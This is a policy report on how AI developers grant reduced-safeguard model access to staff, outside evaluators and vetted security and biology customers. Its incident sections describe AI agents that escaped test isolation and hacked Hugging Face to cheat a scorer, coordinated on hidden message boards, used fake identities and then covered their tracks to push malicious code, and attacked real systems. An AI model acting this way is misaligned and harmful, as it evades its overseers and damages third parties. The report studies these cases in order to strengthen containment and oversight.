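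| Motive: would an insider want to? | Background checks for high-risk roles, records of broken security rules, the number of people flagged as a concern |
| Opportunity: could an insider do it unnoticed? | The number of people at each level of access and the number with reduced-filter versions; logging and the detection of unusual use; rate limits; tests of the defences against an insider whom a foreign state supports |

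The evidence on means mostly counts against giving staff a helpful-only model, because it has the standard model's abilities and is designed not to refuse authorised staff. The case for allowing access then depends on motive and opportunity. Delaney and colleagues concede that even the best personnel checks can't rule out foreign agents, so the case depends mostly on opportunity. They also quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company put sophisticated insiders outside the scope of its security standard at the time because defending against them would take investments it had not yet made.

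The number of people with access to reduced-filter versions is the easiest item in the table to produce and one of the most useful, because a rise is a warning even when nobody has done anything wrong. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers send the evidence on insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, since a detailed account of the defences would help someone trying to defeat them. They designed their format to fit laws that already require reports on internal use. Because the annex is confidential, outsiders have to trust the regulator to read it critically.

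### The Hugging Face incident

Reduced safeguards can also lead to harm when no user is malicious. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that only a few of its staff used. In the test, ExploitGym, AI agents try to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran without production safeguards in an environment meant to cut them off from the internet.

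Some agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied software packages. They found login credentials that other people had left exposed online and used them to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they had improvised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it. METR took no payment for the investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and let the company redact non-public information.

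OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". The company blames training that had rewarded agents for cheating, persisting on tasks that looked impossible, communicating without authorisation and adopting one another's goals. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the agents' tendency to break into out-of-scope systems could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level when they ran with the system prompt and supporting software of its coding product. This suggests that ordinary product safeguards would have helped a great deal, but the experiments changed the agents' instructions and software, so it is still unclear how much the reduced refusals contributed.

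Acting on earlier warnings might have prevented this, but vetting the staff would not have. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the package service. The people in charge did not understand the significance of the message board, and the tests resumed two days later.

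### A procedure for granting access

An access procedure has to guard against both dangerous users and dangerous model behaviour. OpenAI has described its isolation and monitoring in detail, but its limits on users only in outline. The requirements below for a written purpose, a second approver and an expiry date are proposals, though companies may apply similar rules without publishing them.

1. The researcher states the purpose in writing, including the question the work should answer, the subject, and roughly how many requests it needs. The approver can then offer something milder if that would do. A test of hacking ability may need only a model with its filters off and fewer cyber refusals, and a classifier team may need only text that already exists.

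2. The company names each user and the kind of access each one gets. Delaney and colleagues separate sending requests to a model, fine-tuning it and having its weights. Most tests need only the first, and someone who can copy the weights can escape every later step in this list. AI agents count as users too, because an agent that runs under a researcher's account has that researcher's access. OpenAI's statement that few staff used its research model is a partial example of this step.

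3. A second person approves the request. That person should work outside the researcher's team and have no stake in the result. Delaney and colleagues include authorisation by several people among the safeguards that developers should report. The rule has to bind executives as well, and a technical lock that needs two people's credentials will hold up better than a form, since a chief executive can tell a subordinate to sign a form.

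4. Engineers set up an isolated environment. Since the July incident, OpenAI has required high-risk code to run inside virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so that one failure doesn't open a way out. It no longer lets such work reach the internet directly or through another system, apart from a controlled service that supplies stored copies of web content for specific tasks. Shared services and shared passwords need the same scrutiny, because the agents in July communicated through a service that all of them could use.

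5. The system logs every request, answer and action somewhere the user can't alter, and someone else reviews the log. The reviewer needs the authority to stop the work. OpenAI now has automated monitors read its models' written reasoning and actions during training and testing, and they alert security and research staff. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, although it reached that conclusion after improving the monitors with the incident in mind. The logs contain the model's harmful answers, so they need restricted access themselves.

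6. Access ends on a set date, as a customer's exemption should. The company then has to account for every copy, including any models that staff made by fine-tuning the original. Stix and colleagues warn that such derivatives can be hard to track. OpenAI has documented an emergency version of this step. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models behind the incident and locked down the weights. Its staff then found another copy from the same family still running, and shut it down on 29 July.

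## Lending models with safeguards off to outside evaluators

A developer's own staff can test a model without its safeguards, but everyone else then has to trust the company's account of the results. Outside evaluators provide a check. Government evaluators include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and private ones include METR and the security firm Irregular. They can't switch off a closed model's classifiers or retrain it without the developer's help, so they have to borrow a version with weaker safeguards.

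### What evaluators ask for and what they get

Outside evaluators, like a developer's own staff, want to measure a model's ability without refusals interfering. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute switches off developers' cyber classifiers for this reason. Until July 2026, the institute also gave agents internet access by default in its cyber tests, because a human attacker would have it.

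A model's trained refusals remain when its other safeguards are off, so an evaluator may also need a version that refuses less. AISI also tests whether safeguards work, and for that it needs the public version. In February 2026 it published an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. A lender should therefore ask what the evaluator wants to find out before turning anything off.

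In 2024, AISI argued that government bodies have unique expertise in judging national security risks from AI. Late that year, it and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) studied how to secure evaluators' access to models. It found that access varies enormously between countries, companies and individual agreements, with no agreed vocabulary or common framework, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. AISI has described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations", which implies that either company can stop lending its models.

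Anthropic's agreement with METR illustrates how much access a developer can offer. METR is investigating four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic (2026) says METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR needs.

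Evaluators also need enough computing time. AISI has found that letting an agent use more computing changes its measured ability. Its work with Irregular showed that recent models need a lot of computing before testers can see the extent of their hacking skills. If evaluators get a model with its classifiers off but are allowed only short runs, the model could still look safer than it is.

### Who chooses the evaluators

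Developers decide whether to lend AISI the models it wants to test. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that AISI would not get access to the two companies' new models. By then, Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month and had left AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1. The White House had reportedly asked companies to hold models back until after US testing, so a government can also influence which evaluators a company uses. AISI did not lose access to OpenAI's models for good, since it published results for GPT-6.2 Astra in December.

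An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill has a reason to avoid embarrassing that developer. Three days after Kelly's article, AISI published unfavourable findings about OpenAI's flagship model, so it doesn't seem to have held back. But a developer that can refuse access without giving a reason can also drop an evaluator whose findings it dislikes, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from an ordinary scheduling decision.

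Few organisations do this work. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI and is now investigating Anthropic's breaches, and AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review one of its own incidents. A single reviewer can compare several cases, but much of the outside scrutiny depends on one nonprofit staying on good terms with the organisations it reviews.

### AISI's July test

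AISI's own incident happened while AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. It ran seven models 122 times in total and asked each agent to retrieve a protected piece of data. The agents worked in virtual machines with internet access and with the developers' cyber classifiers turned off. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not approved.

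| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. These rates aren't reliable because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI traced most of the 19 actions to a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

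That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, and when someone publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

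GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were less serious. OpenAI (2026) says the model was looking for a way into the simulated network. It reused a login token that another company's agent had left in public, and it exposed a server in its test environment to the internet. The server contained attack code, but the set-up did not work.

AISI gives several reasons why the agents left the range. Errors in some prompts made the task look impossible by legitimate means, although agents also left the range when they had the instructions they needed. The prompt listed the networks that were in scope but did not say how the agents could use the internet. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. There was also a warning sign on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, when AISI reported that it had found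 cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

AISI later used what it had learned from such incidents to test GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before the model's public release, again switching off the cyber classifiers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people install, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had not asked for these attacks. After it rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

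Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It got an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person reading those questions could have refused, so an evaluator that automates the answers gives up an easy chance to stop a run.

AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. The rate on real systems could be lower or higher, though AISI thinks the model might attempt such attacks there too.

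OpenAI's own tests had the opposite result. OpenAI reports in its system card for Astra that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work. Both findings can be true, because AISI set a hacking task and removed the classifiers. But someone who relied only on OpenAI's tests would have expected Astra to behave better than Sol in AISI's test too.

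### Breaches in misconfigured tests

AISI had turned the internet on deliberately, whereas the agents in Anthropic's four incidents had access by mistake. All four incidents took place in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner, and Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access. The models ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released versions.

| Model | Runs | What it did |
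|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository; 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
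| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task |

Anthropic first described the incidents it knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the internet as simulated. It changed its mind after re-running Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with the evidence altered. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, going ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.

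A similar case involved OpenAI's models. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that a test it had meant to isolate was connected to the internet. The fictional target had the same name as a real website. The model broke into the real site and then used credentials it had found to operate it. Irregular also reported related incidents in the same environment with other developers' models.

### Separating containment from relaxed safeguards

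In December 2026, AISI published the results of another test that helps with this question. Two versions of Astra tried to take control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted weakness. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI disabled the models' safeguards. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* notes that this time the models had no internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished.

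AISI also made a configuration error here, which gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. This error only made the measurement less accurate, whereas the errors in Anthropic's and Irregular's tests let agents attack strangers.

| Test | Safeguards | Internet | Agents acted on real outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Cyber classifiers off | On by choice | Yes |
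| Anthropic's four incidents | Cyber safeguards off | On by mistake | Yes |
| Irregular, with OpenAI models | Reduced | On by mistake | Yes |
| AISI, GPT-6 Astra | Cyber classifiers off | Simulated | No |
| AISI, Zero Energy | Off | Off | No |

Safeguards were off or reduced in all five cases, so comparing them can't show how much difference full safeguards would have made. Internet access did vary, and agents reached real systems only where they had it. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But isolation can fail, as it did in the Hugging Face incident.

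Relaxed safeguards probably also contributed to the July incident. AISI's technical report lists them among five possible factors, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. But AISI did not run the same task with the classifiers on, so its results can't show how large the effect was.

Anthropic came closest to such a comparison when it checked afterwards whether its safeguards would have caught its three main incidents. The cyber classifiers of Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three. The classifiers that stop dangerous autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. Monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

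This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. Anthropic was judging its own safeguards on cases it already knew about, and a blocked agent might have tried another route. A classifier that blocks hacking would probably also have stopped the legitimate exercise, long before the agent reached a real target, so the result doesn't show that an evaluator could keep the classifiers on and still learn what it wanted to know.

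In Anthropic's replica of one of these situations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes in training reduced the biased reasoning behind such behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they can tell they are being tested. If the newer models can tell, a lender can't count on the lower rate when something goes wrong on a real network.

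### What a lender has to decide

After the July incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it lends models, covering the scope of the test, requests for internet access or lower safeguards, isolation, credential handling, monitoring, when to stop, and how to report an incident. An access agreement could cover the same subjects. Anthropic has set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Its own pre-release tests now include a misconfigured exercise that has no legitimate solution. Irregular paused the affected evaluations and is writing a paper on containment.

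The developer first has to choose between giving remote access and putting a copy on the evaluator's computers. Remote access protects the weights and lets the developer cut the connection, but it doesn't contain an agent whose commands run on the evaluator's machines. AISI's July runs took place in its own research environment. Having a copy would let a government test the model on secret material that it can't show the developer. But the evaluator would then have to prevent the theft of a model with few safeguards, and Compare the Cloud reports that state-sponsored hackers could exploit the security gaps RUSI found. Remote access is the better default unless the test material is secret.

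Evaluators should use a simulated network unless they can show why they need a live one. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident and resumed most of its testing around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Its teams now have to justify internet access case by case. A simulation is less realistic, since a model may notice it and act differently, but a live test puts at risk outsiders who never agreed to take part. Evaluators should also check that the test environment is isolated before each run, because telling an agent that it has no internet access doesn't disconnect it. They should give fictional targets names that no real organisation can own.

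Someone who can stop the run has to watch it as it happens. Anthropic's seven runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each, and GPT-6 Astra's median run in December took 42.6 hours, so an agent may work through the night. In July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun up to three days earlier. AISI has since added real-time monitoring of each evaluation. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents.

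Records also need checking afterwards. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January breach involving Opus 4.6. Staff discovered it in August after assembling transcripts for METR. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

The agreement should also say whom the evaluator must tell about an incident, and how soon. AISI discovered the July activity on the 28th and told OpenAI on 3 August, the day before OpenAI published its account. AISI also told GitHub, where the agents had posted, before going public. Six days is a long time if other evaluators are running the same model, and Irregular's case shows that one faulty environment can affect several developers. An evaluator should have to alert every lender whose model used the environment, and the owners of any affected systems, within a fixed period such as 24 hours,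 but could send the full explanation later.

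## Granting vetted companies and researchers fewer refusals

Evaluators use a model version with fewer refusals temporarily, to test it, but security firms and laboratories want one for their daily work. There are far more of these organisations than evaluators, so a developer can't watch each one as closely. In 2026 OpenAI began by inviting people to apply and checking who they were, while Anthropic began by choosing a few dozen organisations itself.

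### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, the day it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model the company's first to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its danger scale. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI explained that it checks users because defenders and attackers can make the same request.

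Individuals can join OpenAI's cyber defence programme by verifying their identity online, and companies can ask an OpenAI representative to approve a team, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Approved users then get fewer classifier refusals on OpenAI's existing models. They must still follow the usage policy, and the programme forbids stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission.

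In February, anyone who wanted a more permissive model than this could only express interest in an invitation-only scheme. In April, OpenAI added higher tiers for users willing to prove that they work as defenders, and said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. By August there were several levels:

| Start | Version | Who could get it | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
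| February | Existing models, fewer classifier refusals | Verified individuals and approved teams | Defensive programming, security teaching, vulnerability research |
| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers | Fewer trained refusals; analysis of compiled software without its source code |
| May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | A preview group that protects critical infrastructure | Authorised attack exercises |
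| August | GPT-5.6 Sol with "Daybreak Blue" access | Approved individuals and organisations | Removal of the system-level cyber filters |
| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber with "Daybreak Red" access | Approved users whose work includes advanced research, exploits or attack exercises | Still fewer trained refusals; extra skill at some attack tasks |

Trusted Access for Cyber is now the part of the wider Daybreak programme that controls access, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. OpenAI tightened account security as it made the models refuse less. From June, individuals who used the most permissive models had to turn on phishing-resistant login protection, while organisations could instead attest that their own login system had it. From 1 September, every individual account in Daybreak needed a hardware security key. Users also sign legal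 attestations about their work, and OpenAI monitors what they do.

In the React example from May, each tier went a step further than the one below, but the tiers differed much more sharply on a request that OpenAI published in August. The user asked for a Mac tool that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts a browser's cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused both with its filters on and with Blue access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Cookies can keep a user logged in, so a thief could want this tool as much as a tester would. In May, OpenAI had said its safeguards still blocked credential theft for vetted users. At the top tier, the main safeguards against using such a tool for theft are the user's attestation and OpenAI's monitoring.

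Axios noted that the August tiers came days after OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability. When OpenAI released Astra, it first gave fuller access to a small group of testers. As of 1 November, OpenAI's *Daybreak* page listed no separate admission terms for Astra, but it offered $1 billion of subsidised Daybreak access over six months to local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers.

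### Anthropic's short list and paired models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, counted 40 member companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. Anthropic says there were about 50 initial partners.

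In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the choice with the company's estimate that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

A week later Anthropic released the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to the Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and admitted that it had tuned the classifiers to catch some harmless requests. It lifted the cyber safeguards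 for the Glasswing partners.

The September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also have identical weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how the public version's cyber filter works. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything that looks cyber-related to a second AI model. The filter then blocks or allows the exchange based on both results. Both versions can find flaws in source code, but Fable 5.1 blocks the same work on compiled software, because attackers more often lack the source. OpenAI made a similar distinction in April when it presented analysis of compiled software as a feature of GPT-5.4-Cyber.

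Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. The model started from known crashes in an old version of Firefox and built a full exploit in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. The test left out the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, so the 98% success rate may not carry over to a real browser. In a harder test on Chrome's JavaScript engine, with the defences on, the model gained full control of the code in 222 of 410 runs. Anthropic published no cyber scores for Fable 5.1, because the classifiers fired so consistently that Opus 4.8 was in effect taking the test.

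The difference between the public and restricted versions therefore comes from the classifiers. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, still refused nearly every advanced attack request after OpenAI removed its filters. The companies used different tasks, but the results suggest that someone who got round Fable's classifiers would gain much of what a Glasswing partner has. Anthropic seems aware of this, as it paid outsiders to attack Fable 5's classifiers. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, though the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test.

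Mythos 5.1 isn't a helpful-only model. It refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, although Anthropic's system card describes it as having "no safeguards" in one passage and more permissive safeguards elsewhere. Anthropic used a separate helpful-only variant to test how well the model could run an influence campaign. That variant scored in the range the company associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the campaign targeted simulated people and the test had become too easy.

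Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, and cooperates somewhat more with misuse. A vetted user who falsely claims to own a server is therefore more likely to get the model's help, so the approval should list the systems the user may test, and somebody should check the logs against that list.

### Biology programmes

OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind for life-science research. At launch, OpenAI offered it only to qualified business customers in the United States, including the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. Companies go through a governance review, and government and public-health teams can also apply for reviewed access. OpenAI later reported that an updated version scored 63.2% on a test of how well models help with real laboratory protocols,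 compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms of a separate programme for biology work on its general models. The applicant must have a verifiable identity and employer, authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The institution must have a channel for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders such as periodic access reviews, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. It must report suspected unauthorised access or misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI may suspend access without a refund. The customer pays for third-party claims over use that breaks the terms, unless it is a government body that the law exempts.

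These terms make the customer responsible for much of the supervision. That suits biology better than cybersecurity, because a university or drug company usually has a safety office already, while a capable security researcher may work alone. A small biology start-up could struggle to meet the terms, though.

Anthropic relaxes its safeguards one subject at a time. In June it planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of researchers while keeping the cyber safeguards. By September it had a Life Sciences Verification Program for this purpose. Researchers needed this access because Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to the older model.

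### Wide verification compared with a short list

Verification reaches more defenders than a partner list like Glasswing's. Glasswing had roughly 200 organisations after its June expansion, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the figure is only 100,000, the list covered 0.2% of them. This percentage somewhat understates Glasswing's benefit, because a repair in widely used software protects everyone who runs it, but such repairs don't fix a hospital's own badly configured network. Some important defenders were also missing from the list. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that a group of outsiders got hold of Mythos before CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, did.

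A short list of approved organisations should keep out bad recipients better than a long list of individuals, but the advantage is smaller than it appears because each organisation can give many employees access. If 50 organisations each give the model to 100 employees, 5,000 people can use it, comparable to the thousands of individuals OpenAI planned to admit. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the first Glasswing partners. OpenAI checks individual applicants itself, whereas Anthropic checks an organisation and lets it decide which of its employees to trust.

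The access a bad recipient gets also matters. A fraudulent applicant at OpenAI's lowest tier still faced most of the trained refusals, while any Glasswing user had the strongest hacking model Anthropic had released. The better design therefore depends on how many legitimate requests each group's access frees for every harmful one it allows. Starting with a short list of users is easier to justify for a model that can break into well-defended systems than for one that mostly explains known techniques.

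OpenAI made favouritism its main argument against Anthropic's approach. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. The concern is reasonable, because a security vendor with Mythos can sell a service that its rivals can't, and a developer might favour its largest customers without meaning to. Anthropic did publish a criterion, the number of people an attack would affect, but it favours large organisations almost by definition.

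OpenAI can check passports by computer, but somebody still has to judge whether a person's work justifies access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. The company's February scheme for permissive models was by invitation. Applicants to any company's programme would benefit from knowing the criteria for each tier and being able to appeal.

The designs have since become more similar. OpenAI keeps its most permissive models for a smaller group, and security teams can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for reduced safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. In August, Anthropic promised to add access to Mythos-class models.

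Both companies also let more people benefit from their cyber models without giving them direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which Mythos 5 works in the background and the user receives only a patch or a security alert. Business customers can use it this way through Claude Security, which scans code and suggests repairs. OpenAI helps security vendors build its cyber models into their products. The user cannot ask for an exploit, but a list of flaws in open-source code would still be useful to an attacker, so the product should check whether the customer owns or maintains the code it scans.

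### Flaws found and fixed

After one month, Glasswing's partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

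Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and these findings were checked more thoroughly. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 of them and confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were high or critical. If the partners relied on the model's own ratings, their total of 10,000 could be too high by a similar proportion.

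Far fewer flaws have been fixed. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 of the serious ones to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. In June, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws, apparently of all severities, and 97 fixes. Part of the delay is normal, because maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw is published. But several told Anthropic they were short of people, and some asked it to slow down.

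OpenAI's comparable project, Patch the Planet, pairs the company's models with human experts who write and test repairs before maintainers see them. By November it had covered 65 projects, identified 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches. Maintainers had accepted 458 patches, which is 69% of those produced and 24% of the number of issues. These percentages suggest that maintainers need finished patches more than further reports. They don't show which company's model is better, because OpenAI's project had run for longer by November than Anthropic's had by May.

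The figures don't show how much of this is due to fewer refusals, because Mozilla compared a new model with an older, weaker one, and the companies did much of the open-source work themselves. A fair test would give the same model to similar teams at two access levels and count the flaws each team fixed. The figures also leave out rejected applications, suspended accounts and confirmed misuse, so they cover the programmes' benefits but not their drawbacks.

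### Compromised access

The best-known failure happened on 7 April, the first day of Mythos Preview, when a small group in a private chat on the messaging service Discord got into the model. According to Bloomberg's reporting, which Quiroz-Gutierrez summarised, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group used the model continuously and still had access about two weeks later, when Bloomberg published the story.

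Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to Mythos through a supplier's environment, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The chat group that got in reportedly launched no cyberattacks. Lindner concluded that China must already have the model too, but his only evidence was how easily the group had got in.

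Monitoring for harmful requests would probably have missed these users, since they don't seem to have made any. To detect them, the developer would have had to check each connection against a list of approved people and devices, including those at its contractors. Developers should also require a personal credential from everyone who connects to a model at a guessable address.

An ordinary stolen account is easier to guard against. A hardware key stops a thief who has only the password, though not one who controls the user's computer. The signs of a takeover are a new device or country, unusual working hours, or sudden interest in systems the customer has never tested. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* reports that OpenAI also plans stronger barriers against unauthorised people joining the programme, which would help against false identities.

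### A recipient who passes access on

An approved user may lend an account to a colleague, resell it, or build a product that exposes more of the model than the developer agreed to. If each person has a separate login, the developer can look for accounts that are used in two places at once or far more than one person could use them. Neither pattern stands out when a company's employees share credentials. To check a product, the developer can pose as a customer and try to get it to write an exploit.

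An approved user can also share the model's output, such as code, without sharing the login, which leaves nothing unusual in the access records. The developer may learn of this only when investigators find the same code in a real attack, and only if the developer still has the conversation that produced it.

### Customers whose data the developer can't inspect

Since June, Anthropic has required every customer of its Mythos-class models, including those using other companies' platforms, to let it keep their data for 30 days. It does this partly to catch attacks spread over many requests that each look innocent alone. Anthropic promises not to train new models on the data, logs each time an employee looks at it, and deletes almost all of it after 30 days.

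Keeping records for thirty days would have covered the two weeks before the Discord story appeared. But if an intrusion had surfaced after three months, the developer would have had no record of how it began. A developer that keeps no records has to rely on signs such as request volume, on the customer's own logs, or on a warning from outside. OpenAI's 24-hour reporting rule for biology helps if one dishonest employee misuses the access, but an institution that misuses the access itself won't report it. A customer that refuses retention should therefore keep its own logs, let an independent auditor read them, and start at a lower tier.

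### Smaller and foreign defenders left out

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including the company's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to comply. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor, already known flaws. Anthropic later restored access.

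The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A developer that knew each user's nationality could have kept the models running for Americans, including defenders. But this would also have made it easier for a government to cut off everyone else, including hospitals in other countries that may run the same vulnerable software.

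Small organisations face other obstacles. They may have nobody to complete an application, no established reputation and little money for computing. OpenAI's $1 billion in subsidies helps with the cost of computing but not with passing the checks. The same is true of the $35 million in credits that Anthropic set aside in August for groups that secure open-source software.

Security monitoring will never detect that defenders lack access, because people without access leave no logs. A developer could notice the problem by publishing figures on applications, approvals and waiting times by country and size of organisation, but approval rates alone would mislead. If ten defenders in a country apply and nine are approved, the approval rate is 90%, even if thousands more never applied. The developer would have to ask some of those who never applied why they didn't.

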